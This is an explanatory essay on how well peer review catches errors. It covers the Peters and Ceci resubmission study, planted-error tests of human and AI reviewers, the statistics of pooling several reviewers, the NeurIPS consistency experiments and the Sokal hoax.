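Peters and Ceci planted no errors, so their study couldn't measure whether reviewers can spot flaws, although people sometimes cite these rejections as proof that they can't. The only known fault in each manuscript was that it had already been published, which 35 of the 38 editors and reviewers missed. Many referees rejected the manuscripts for "serious methodological flaws". Those referees may have been wrong. If the flaws were real, the original referees had either missed them or reported them to an editor who published the article anyway.

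The economist Chris Blattman took the second possibility seriously. He wrote in *Science fails us again (or, how consistent is the peer review process?)* that it would not surprise him if the median psychology paper had flawed methods. Without an independent check of the articles, nobody can say which set of referees was right, but the study does show that referees at the same journal can reach opposite verdicts on the same paper.

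It is unclear whether the invented names caused the rejections. Critics point out that nine papers is a very small sample and that the study had no control group. For comparison, Peters and Ceci would have needed to resubmit some of the articles under the original names or equally prestigious ones.

The lack of a control group is a serious weakness because these journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If neither a paper's earlier acceptance nor the names on it affected its chances, the journals would reject 7.2 of the nine articles on average, and would have a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight. The result is therefore what one would expect if review were close to a lottery, with no prejudice against unknown authors. This is plausible because Mahoney's reviewers agreed so little. The agreement between their recommendations was 0.30, where 1 is perfect, although they had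 predicted 0.72. However, the sample is large enough to support a conclusion about consistency. If articles that had already passed review had an even chance of passing again, the journals would reject at least eight of the nine only about 2% of the time.

Critics also argue that standards may have changed. A finding that was new when the journal first published it might add little two years later, and a referee would be right to say so. Peters and Ceci considered several interpretations of their results, and their best reply to this one is that the referees cited serious methodological flaws. A paper does not acquire such flaws because its topic has become familiar, and leading journals are unlikely to have raised their standards of method so far in under three years. But this reply does not make up for the missing control group. The names may have contributed to the rejections, but without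 a control group the study cannot show how much.

### Looking harder at doubtful claims

Emerson's and Mahoney's main results support the idea that people look harder for faults in a paper when they already doubt its conclusion or would have preferred a different one. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on Peters and Ceci, Armstrong (1982) drew a mocking "author's formula" from his review of research on journals. Under this formula, authors who want their papers accepted should not challenge existing beliefs or obtain surprising results.

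Extra suspicion of surprising results can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a treatment works and believes that one study in five has a serious flaw, and that sound studies give the right answer nine times in ten but flawed studies only half the time. By the reviewer's assumptions, a study that finds the treatment works has a 13% chance of being flawed, while a study that finds it doesn't has a 41% chance. A reviewer with time to check only one should check the second. But this makes flaws in papers with expected results more likely to get through, and if the reviewer is wrong about the treatment, those papers most need checking.

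Reviewers may also notice just as many errors in papers they like but report fewer of them. The figure of eight children in Mahoney's paper really was a typing error, and a sympathetic reviewer might have seen no need to mention it. The trials counted only what reviewers wrote, so they cannot show whether reviewers read the papers they disliked more closely or just reported more of the errors they noticed.

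Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about a Scandinavian experiment that gives weaker support. Reviewers received the same paper in either English or their own language. They rated the English version more highly and missed more of its planted errors. They may have trusted English papers more, but errors are also harder to spot in a second language.

Emerson's trial gives the best estimate of how much a paper's result affects error detection, because it was much larger than Mahoney's and its errors were deliberate. Reviewers found twice as many errors when the result was less welcome, though the gain was less than half an error per reviewer. The effect did not appear in Okike's and Godlee's trials, which varied whether reviewers saw the authors' names. This suggests that reviewers check more when they dislike a result than when they don't know the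 author, but the conclusion is tentative because no trial has varied both on the same manuscript.

The preference for positive results also looks weaker outside these experiments. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), a difference that was not statistically significant. The recommendations in Emerson's trial correspond to an odds ratio of about 9. The two figures are not fully comparable, because editors make the final decision and authors may submit only their better negative studies. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports that a later field experiment with dummy submissions in psychology also found a preference for significant results, but a smaller one than most earlier studies of this kind.

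Nor did doubt make reviewers thorough. Those who read Emerson's no-difference version still missed more than four of the five errors on average.

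## Planted-error tests of AI reviewers and of people assisted by AI

Language models now review many papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, used them to review all 22,977 submissions to its main track. To measure what these reviewers catch, researchers plant errors in papers, as Baxt, Godlee and Schroter did with human referees. Models are convenient to test because they can read the same paper many times, with and without the errors, and not remember earlier readings. A review also often costs less than a dollar.

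### Short papers with one error each

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, ran one of the first such tests. They wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate error, such as a faulty mathematical step or a false inference from data, and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to check the claims. They tried three prompts, collected three responses to each, and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses identified it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors, and eight other models found none.

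A referee writes one report, so the success rate of a single response is a fairer measure. The results table in *ReviewerGPT?* shows 45 correct detections in 117 responses, or 38%. Liu and Shah described GPT-4's performance as comparable to that of the human reviewers in the medical trials, but they did not give their test papers to any human readers. Finding the only error in a very short paper, when told to look for one, also differs from refereeing a full manuscript.

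In the six papers where GPT-4 failed, the text did not include a complete proof of the false claim. The model would have needed outside knowledge to recognise that the claim was wrong, much as the BMJ's reviewers did to catch errors of context. GPT-4 also did poorly on medical papers. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* (Lee, Lee and Yoo, 2025) reports that Kadi and Aslaner gave it 15 short medical articles. GPT-4 overlooked major problems, such as titles that did not match the contents, and focused on typing errors.

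### One hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used full papers and much newer models. He listed 62 kinds of error found in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten published papers. He gave the papers to several versions of GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and to two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Another language model compared their comments with the list of planted errors. The table shows some of the results.

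| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

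Systems that made more comments usually caught more errors. The best one made about 51 comments on each paper and caught seven of the ten planted errors. Nobody checked whether its other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers had faults of their own, but a system that objected to everything would also have scored well on this test. Claude Opus 4.8 caught seven fewer of the 100 errors than the older Opus 4.6, perhaps because it made fewer comments, though so small a gap may not mean much.

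All the systems together caught 93 errors, because different models missed different ones. Running the same model three times added nothing.

The score of 71 depends heavily on which errors Litvak chose. The models found his first set so easily that the test did not separate them, so he replaced it with harder errors, many of which he made by deleting text. The best score would have been much higher with the first set and lower with still harder errors. He says he does not know how closely his errors resemble those in ordinary papers. He designed the test with help from Claude and checked only some of the errors by hand, so a few of them may not be errors.

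### Missing text

The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. For example, in one paper Litvak removed the authors' statements about preregistration, the practice of publicly recording a study's plan before collecting the data. He also removed their assurance that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

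A reader can often find a changed number because it contradicts another passage, but noticing a deleted sentence requires knowing what a paper of that kind should contain. Litvak, citing the AbsenceBench test, reports that models are bad at identifying what is missing from an edited document even when they are also given the original.

A checklist might help, as it did Chauvin's novices, because it turns an omission into a question that the reader has to answer. Liu and Shah tried something similar with GPT-4, asking it to check the relevant parts of papers against 119 conference checklist questions to which authors had answered "yes". GPT-4 was right 86.6% of the time. The authors' answers were also right 86.6% of the time, so a model that always agreed with them would have had the same score.

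GPT-4 disagreed with three-quarters of the roughly 16 answers that the authors had got wrong. Its overall accuracy implies that it also wrongly rejected about a dozen of the 103 correct answers. An editor checking these disagreements would have found roughly half of them justified, which is useful if each takes a minute to check.

### Errors of four types, and clean copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms as well as detection. They used one clean copy and three doctored copies of each of 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics from April 2026 and 15 in machine learning from July, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. A language model planted four errors in each doctored copy, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general text. The errors had three grades of severity. One astrophysics paper had too few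 equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

Many of the numerical errors were contradictions that a careful reader could catch with simple arithmetic. One paper claimed that a method was about 200 times faster, cutting a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered version changed 4 minutes to 6, which is inconsistent with the claimed speedup. The citation errors were usually harder to find. In one, a percentage attributed to an earlier study was changed from 14.3% to 16.5%, which a reader could detect only by looking up that study or already knowing it.

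Zubeldia and colleagues tested three leading models with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 978-line prompt that told them what to check. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models, uses programs to check calculations, and retrieves the papers a manuscript cites. The table gives the share of planted errors each reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
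|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5.5 reached 68.9% there with a shorter version of the long prompt, and the difference between that and Skepthical's score could be due to chance.

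Detection rates depended as much on the type of error as on the model. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 80% of the errors in numbers but only 18% of the citation errors. It found 58% of the citation errors in the machine-learning papers, probably because it had learned more of that literature in training. Skepthical, which read the cited papers, found about half of the citation errors in both fields.

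Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs and open files, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, even with the long prompt. That prompt did get it to check calculations, and it wrote 21 short programs for the astrophysics papers. When it had only the one-sentence request, it read each paper and replied without running any checks. It found 29% of the errors that way, compared with 61% with the long prompt.

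More severe errors were easier to find, but the three strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Some of the subtle errors were only typing mistakes or small changes of notation, which a sensible referee might notice but not report.

Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the share of each reviewer's complaints about the clean copies that were clearly false. The share was below 10% for most systems, but between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three models with the long prompt on the machine-learning papers. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. On the machine-learning papers, two-thirds of the leading systems' mathematical complaints were false.

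These rates may be too favorable, because software did nearly all the judging. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics preprints without planted errors, and only 2.8% of them counted as false. Either the average preprint had about seven real or arguable faults, or the judging was too lenient. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the complaints about mathematics, so that judging was not independent. A human checked the scoring of planted errors in one paper, but nobody checked the scoring of false alarms in a similar way.

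### Studies with low detection rates

AI reviewers look much worse in other tests. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. Each of the 713 doctored papers contained one planted error that undermined a main claim. Five models then had up to ten guesses per paper to quote the erroneous passage. GPT 5 located the most errors, 39.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located the fewest, 19.8%.

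Xi and colleagues removed easy errors. After a first round of filtering, they asked the model that had planted each error to find it in a fresh session, and discarded the error if the model found it. GPT 5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 errors it had planted that reached this stage. In the final test, it found 31% of its own errors that remained. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first search used the papers' source files and a stricter scoring rule. Even so, the same model would have scored considerably better on a test that kept the easy errors.

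Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two models that anyone can download and run, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. He planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and made sure the evidence against each error remained in the paper. The models found 12.1% of the errors when he asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when he added a sentence telling them to check the paper's claims against its tables and figures.

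Letting the models see the figures made them slightly worse at finding errors and raised the scores they gave. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. The models' scores were nearly useless. Working from the text alone, the models gave at least 7 out of 10 to the papers that human reviewers clearly wanted to reject and scored 3.4 on average.

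Alharbi also varied the authors' supposed affiliations, much as Okike did with surgeons' names. Neither prestigious universities nor invented obscure ones changed the models' scores or the number of errors they found. In this respect the models were fairer than Okike's reviewers, but the models gave nearly every paper about the same score, so their scores could not have varied much with affiliation.

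Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested their own reviewing system on 115 papers with one logical error each. ProReviewer keeps a log of claims to verify and selects what to read next based on what it has found so far. It caught 27% of the errors. The other systems, some of which ran on a model roughly 50 times larger, caught 2% to 21%.

ProReviewer sometimes recorded a planted error in its log but left it out of the review. Fang and colleagues counted these cases as misses, so the objection that such tests undercount the errors human referees notice also applies to tests of some AI reviewers.

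### Why the rates differ

The table shows the best result in each study. Where papers contained several errors, the number per copy is an average.

| Study | Best reviewer | Errors planted | Errors per copy | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | GPT-4 | 13 | 1 | 54% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5 | 713 | 1 | 39% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 100 | 10 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 177 | 4 | 71% |
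| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 180 | 4 | 81% |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large | 145 | 2.6 | 25% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer | 115 | 1 | 27% |

Differences in models and prompts could explain most of this spread. On the same 180 errors in machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt found 11%, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81%. Alharbi and Fang and colleagues used mostly open models, so their low rates are poor evidence of what GPT-5.5 would miss.

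The tests also used different kinds of errors. Litvak rejected errors that models found easily, as did Xi and colleagues, while Zubeldia and colleagues kept blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to 115%. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers tried to defeat the models. It can still show which of two models is better, but not what share of the errors in ordinary papers either would catch. To estimate that share, researchers would need to know how common each type of error is in real manuscripts, which Litvak lists as an open problem.

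Scoring rules also affect the results. *FLAWS* counted a model as successful if it quoted the right passage, even if it didn't explain what was wrong. When only the first guess counted, a model's success rate fell from 39% to 9%. Alharbi required the review to identify both where the error was and what was wrong. The number of errors in each paper may also affect the results, but no one has tested this by giving the same models the same errors separately and together.

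The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Later models may well do better, especially on errors that researchers selected because GPT-5 missed them.

### Comparison with human referees

None of these planted-error tests had people search the papers for the errors. Three researchers with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample for *FLAWS*, but only to judge whether the planted errors were real and whether the models had found them. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5, at 71%, is better than the human reviewers who found about 30% of the major errors in the medical trials, because the papers, errors and instructions were all different. The BMJ's reviewers also had to decide what was worth writing down, while GPT-5.5 could make 51 comments on a paper without penalty. A fair comparison would give people and models the same doctored manuscripts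 and limit how many points each could raise.

Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers on the same papers, but did not plant errors. They used 82 papers with public referee reports from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the first submitted versions. Forty-five scientists then judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

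GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined the three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human referees, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. They also had weaknesses that the humans did not, such as ignorance of a subfield's conventions and a tendency to exaggerate small problems.

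Part of GPT-5.2's advantage may come from a limit on the number of criticisms. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to give at most five, while the human referees made nearly nine on average. A referee who had to choose five would probably drop the weakest ones and score better. Because nobody knows how many flaws the 82 papers contained, the study can't show what both kinds of reviewer missed. AI and human reviewers did notice different things. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human referee had made, about the same share as another human referee did.

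### People who check AI output

A list of possible errors is useful only if somebody can tell which ones are real, and that takes time. The scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, a person would need about eight hours to check the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on a typical paper in Litvak's test. An editor wouldn't need to write down as much, but few editors or referees could spend even half that time on one manuscript.

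Ranking the comments would help if the real errors came near the top. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5's first choice was right for 9% of the papers, and at least one of its first three was right for 19%. A person who checked only the top three passages for each paper would therefore see at most half of the errors that GPT 5 could find with ten guesses, and would still have to recognise them as errors.

References to the evidence can make an AI review easier to check. ProReviewer links each criticism to entries in its log, and Fang and colleagues had two human reviewers follow these links for 120 criticisms. The log supported nearly all of them, but about one entry in eight misrepresented the paper, often because the system had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table. Overall, 84% of the criticisms were supported by the log and relied on entries that matched the paper. Checking the review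 only against the log would have missed most of the faulty criticisms.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier OpenAI paper, tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in short summaries. Other people had made some of the summaries misleading on purpose. Participants who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and they found the deliberate flaws about 50% more often.

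For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into model-written code. Models trained to criticise code caught more of these bugs than human reviewers paid by OpenAI. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. However, the models also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a person who trusted them.

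People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In that experiment, the people mainly helped by removing false alarms, which is easier with a short piece of code than with a full manuscript whose data the reader can't see.

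## How much a second and third reviewer add

Editors usually have reports from more than one referee, so a single referee's detection rate understates how many errors a journal catches. A second or third referee will catch some errors that the first missed, but fewer if referees tend to miss the same ones.

### The pooling formula

Suppose that each of *n* reviewers has the same probability *p* of finding a particular error, and that whether one finds it has no bearing on whether another does. Each reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

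1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

On the first BMJ paper, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, which makes *p* about 0.29. Two such reviewers would find 49% of the errors and three would find 64%. Each extra reviewer adds less, because more of what they find is already in another reviewer's report. The second adds 20 percentage points, the third 15 and the fourth 10. Even so, by this calculation, ten reviewers would find 97%.

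### Errors of unequal difficulty

The formula overestimates how many errors additional reviewers will find when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 50% of reviewers find each of the easy errors in a paper, only 7% find each of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both. A single reviewer still finds about 29% of the errors on average. Three reviewers find 87.5% of the easy errors but only 20% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. Ten reviewers find nearly all the easy errors but only about half of the hard ones, or 76% overall.

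For two reviewers, the size of the shortfall is easy to state. If the detection rate varies from error to error with mean *p* and variance *v*, two reviewers find on average

1 − (1 − *p*)² − *v*.

In the example, every error's rate is 0.215 above or below the mean, so the variance *v* is 0.215², or about 0.046. The simple formula gives 49%, and subtracting *v* lowers that to 44%.

The errors in the BMJ trial differed in difficulty. Reviewers reported biased randomisation most often, and the rates among those who did and did not recommend rejection suggest an overall rate of about 50%. The remaining 2.08 errors in the average report must have come from the other eight.

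These constraints set upper and lower bounds on what a group of reviewers would find. In the best case, reviewers found each of the other eight errors 26% of the time. In the worst case, they found four of the eight as often as they found the biased randomisation, a fifth 8% of the time, and the last three never. The table compares these two cases with the simpler examples.

| Assumption about the errors | One reviewer | Two | Three | Ten |
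|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 29% | 49% | 64% | 97% |
| Half at 50%, half at 7% | 29% | 44% | 54% | 76% |
| BMJ paper, best case | 29% | 49% | 63% | 96% |
| BMJ paper, worst case | 29% | 43% | 51% | 62% |

Three reviewers would thus have reported between half and two-thirds of the major errors, if their misses were otherwise independent. Errors about a study's context were especially hard to find, so two-thirds is probably too high. Unequal difficulty is a moderate problem for a journal that uses two or three referees. It matters much more to anyone who tries to make up for weak reviewers by adding many more, because the result then depends almost entirely on whether they catch the hardest errors.

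Some of the BMJ's reviewers were clearly better than others, but if an editor picks reviewers at random, the average detection rate over many papers still follows the formula, with *p* as the average reviewer's chance of finding the error. The result for any one paper depends more on luck, since some papers get three good reviewers and others get three poor ones. The average falls only if weak reviewers tend to end up on the same papers.

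### Reviewers who think alike

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they learned the same things. Suppose a quarter of the errors in a field's papers rest on an assumption the whole field accepts, such as a standard test that does not suit the data. No reviewer from that field notices these errors, and each reviewer finds 38% of the others. A single reviewer again finds 29% of all errors on average, but three together find 57%, ten find 74%, and no number of reviewers from the field finds more than 75%.

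The calculation is the same as for unequal difficulty, and an editor who sees only the reports can't tell the two apart. But an error that is hard for everyone to find calls for more time or better evidence, while one that is hard only for people with a certain training may be obvious to a reviewer with a different background.

Reviewers of medical trials seem to miss the same gaps in reporting because they share the same training. Patel notes that many reviewers still do not understand what reporting guidelines are or why journals need them, although they had been available for two decades. In Chauvin's study, a manuscript's usual reviewers together flagged only 20% of the incomplete items, far fewer than novices with a checklist did. Another reviewer with the same background would probably have added little. The two trials in which a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts also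 fit this explanation, because a statistician is likely to notice different things from a clinician.

Shared habits also matter, because extra reviewers won't catch an error in a proof if they all skip the proof. In 2021, the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Reviewers who chose 3, "fairly confident", were also stating that "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

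Tests of AI reviewers give more direct evidence that variety helps. Litvak's different systems together caught 93 of his 100 planted errors, while the best single system caught 71. Repeated runs of a single model caught no additional errors. Copies of one person, as in an amplification tree, might behave more like the repeated runs.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how far reviewers agree by having two separate committees judge the same submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, as the conference's programme chairs, and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two groups, which both reviewed all the chosen papers. In each group, at least three reviewers read each paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees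 the reviews, helped decide whether to accept it. The reviewers did not know which papers were in the experiment, but the area chairs did.

The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. This time they didn't tell the area chairs which papers were in the experiment either, and the results were similar.

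| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Disagreement on a quarter of the papers is high for two committees that each rejected roughly three-quarters of what they saw. They would have agreed on most papers even if they had decided at random. For random decisions with an acceptance rate *a*, the expected disagreement is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which gives the third row of the table. The committees disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

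The 2021 figure also counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in review scores comes from personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general harshness, and an opinion peculiar to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the effect of harshness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation. They then simulated two committees reviewing the same papers, with reviewers whose personal opinions were independent. Adding reviewers made the decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns. With three reviewers per paper, each committee would have accepted about 63% of the papers that the other accepted.

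The real figure in 2014 was about 50%, with a margin of error wide enough to include 63%. In 2021 it was 49%, and with about 200 acceptances on each side, chance is unlikely to explain the gap from 63%. Reviewers on the same committee may influence one another, so that three reports contain fewer than three independent opinions. The simulation also left out the discussions and the area chairs' own judgement, and personal opinion may have counted for more in 2021 than in 2014. Some authors added to the disagreement by putting more effort into answering the committee that gave them higher scores. For 50 papers, they replied only to that committee, but just two of these papers were accepted, so they account for little of the disagreement.

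### Disagreement about merit

The NeurIPS figures don't belong in the pooling formula, because they don't measure how often committees find different errors. The committees were judging whether papers deserved a place at a selective conference, which depends on novelty and importance as well as correctness. Two reviewers can overlook the same wrong proof and still disagree about whether the theorem is interesting, or both spot a flaw and disagree about how much it matters.

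Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99 of them. Respondents described the paper as borderline in 48% of the responses. The committees also disagreed about the best papers at close to the rate expected by chance, probably because taste counts for most there. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

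In some of the splits, one committee had found a faulty proof, a methodological flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers had decided to accept any paper that either committee recommended, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers on these grounds. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, so they jointly set conditions for acceptance, and both papers eventually got in. These six cases are a small part of the 203, but they exclude lesser errors and any error that both committees missed.

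Even the optimistic formula predicts many such splits. If a committee of three reviewers has a 64% chance of finding a given error, exactly one of two committees will find it 46% of the time. To test whether reviewers miss errors independently, researchers would have to compare, for each error, how often two reviewers both miss it with how often they would by chance alone. This comparison would be possible in the BMJ trial, where hundreds of reviewers read the same doctored papers, but not in the NeurIPS experiments, where nobody knew which errors the papers contained.

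Closer agreement between the committees would not have shown that they were right either. Cortes and Lawrence write that "consistency does not imply correctness", giving the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They add that it may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, so that one type of good paper does not lose out every time. The same reasoning applies to finding errors, where a second reviewer who always agrees with the first does not help the editor.

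### False alarms and conflicting reports

False alarms accumulate in the same way as detections. If each reviewer independently has a probability *f* of wrongly flagging a sound paper, the probability that at least one of *n* reviewers flags it is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table uses the same invented reviewer as before, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and shows what an editor could expect from three such reviewers under two different rules.

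| Rule for flagging a paper | Flawed papers flagged (of 20) | Sound papers flagged (of 180) | Share of flagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Any of three reviewers flags it | 16 | 49 | 24% |
| At least two of three flag it | 7 | 5 | 58% |

With three reviewers, an editor who acts on any complaint catches twice as many flawed papers as with one, but has to deal with nearly three times as many false alarms. Acting only when at least two reviewers agree removes most of the false alarms. It also catches fewer flawed papers than a single reviewer would, even though three people have reviewed each paper. This happens whenever each reviewer is more likely to miss a flaw than to find it. At the BMJ's average detection rate, requiring two of three reviewers to agree would catch only 20% of the major errors.

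A real error will therefore often appear in just one report. By the simple formula, about two-thirds of the errors that three BMJ reviewers found would appear in only one of their reports. In the example with easy and hard errors, about half would. An editor who treats a lone complaint as an outlier loses most of the benefit of the extra reviewers. But many lone complaints are mistaken or trivial, so the editor has to look at the evidence for each one.

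Reviewers' reports alone sometimes don't show whether a complaint is justified. In the 2021 experiment, one NeurIPS committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. If every flag was justified and both committees had the same chance of noticing each problem, that chance was about 13%, and some 170 of the 882 papers needed an ethics review. If most of the flags were unnecessary, the number that needed one could be very small. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

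Access to another committee's reviews does not necessarily resolve a disagreement either. The area chairs and their supervisors could read the other committee's reviews and discussion before they answered the survey. In 45% of the responses they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right.

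## Sokal's article and other single hoaxes

The best-known hoax on an academic journal is a long article on physics and politics by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, published it in spring 1996. That May, Sokal announced in *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life, that he had deliberately filled it with nonsense. The editors had accepted the article on their own judgement, without an outside referee, and their accounts of that decision are more informative than the acceptance itself.

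### What Sokal wrote

In *Transgressing the Boundaries*, Sokal (1996) pretended to draw political lessons from quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. He opened by dismissing belief in a world independent of human beings as "dogma". In the next paragraph he declared that physical reality is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". After surveying modern physics, he called for a science that serves progressive politics and a new mathematics to go with it.

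Many of the absurdities start from something true. Einstein's equations keep the same form however physicists label the points of space and time. Sokal concluded from this that pi and Newton's gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, were no longer constant and had become products of history. That doesn't follow, just as redrawing the grid on a map changes the coordinates of every town without moving any of them. Newton's constant is still constant in Einstein's theory. A circle on a curved surface can have a different ratio of circumference to diameter, but pi is still about 3.14159.

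Another passage presents the "morphogenetic field" as a promising theory of quantum gravity. Sokal argued that this field fills all space, acts on all matter, and is a symmetric second-rank tensor, the type of mathematical object physicists use to describe gravity. He had made up the connection, but the argument resembles a physicist's because it lists the properties of gravity and finds them all in another field. In his confession, *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, he described the field as a bizarre New Age idea of Rupert Sheldrake's and added that even Sheldrake did not link it to quantum gravity.

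Other jokes are puns. Sokal compared mathematicians who accept standard set theory to liberal feminists who settle for legal equality and the right to choose an abortion, because set theory has an "axiom of equality" and an "axiom of choice". Neither axiom has anything to do with politics. Under the first, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained the second in a letter to Lingua Franca, printed in its *Mystery Science Theater* (1996): given any collection of sets that do not overlap, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each.

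A reader would need some physics to be sure that the passages on pi and the morphogenetic field are wrong. But the pun on equality should make anyone suspicious, and so should the lack of any argument connecting physics to the political conclusions. Sokal found it understandable that the editors could not judge the technical parts, which was why he thought they should have consulted a scientist. He was more surprised that they overlooked how illogical the whole article was.

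Sokal described how he wrote the hoax in an afterword, also titled *Transgressing the Boundaries* (1996). The article mixed truths, half-truths and falsehoods with a few meaningless sentences. He had wanted more of the meaningless ones but found them hard to write. He also exploited words such as "linear", "chaos" and "complex", which have both a technical and an everyday sense. All the works he cited were real and all his quotations were accurate, so checking the references would not have exposed the hoax.

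### How the editors came to publish it

*Social Text* did not use referees. An editorial collective chose what to print. Bruce Robbins, who was co-editor at the time, recalled thirty years later in *Belittled Magazine* that Sokal's article got only four readings, all positive. He says Stanley Aronowitz, one of the journal's founders, pushed hardest for acceptance. Sokal had mentioned Aronowitz nineteen times in the text and notes.

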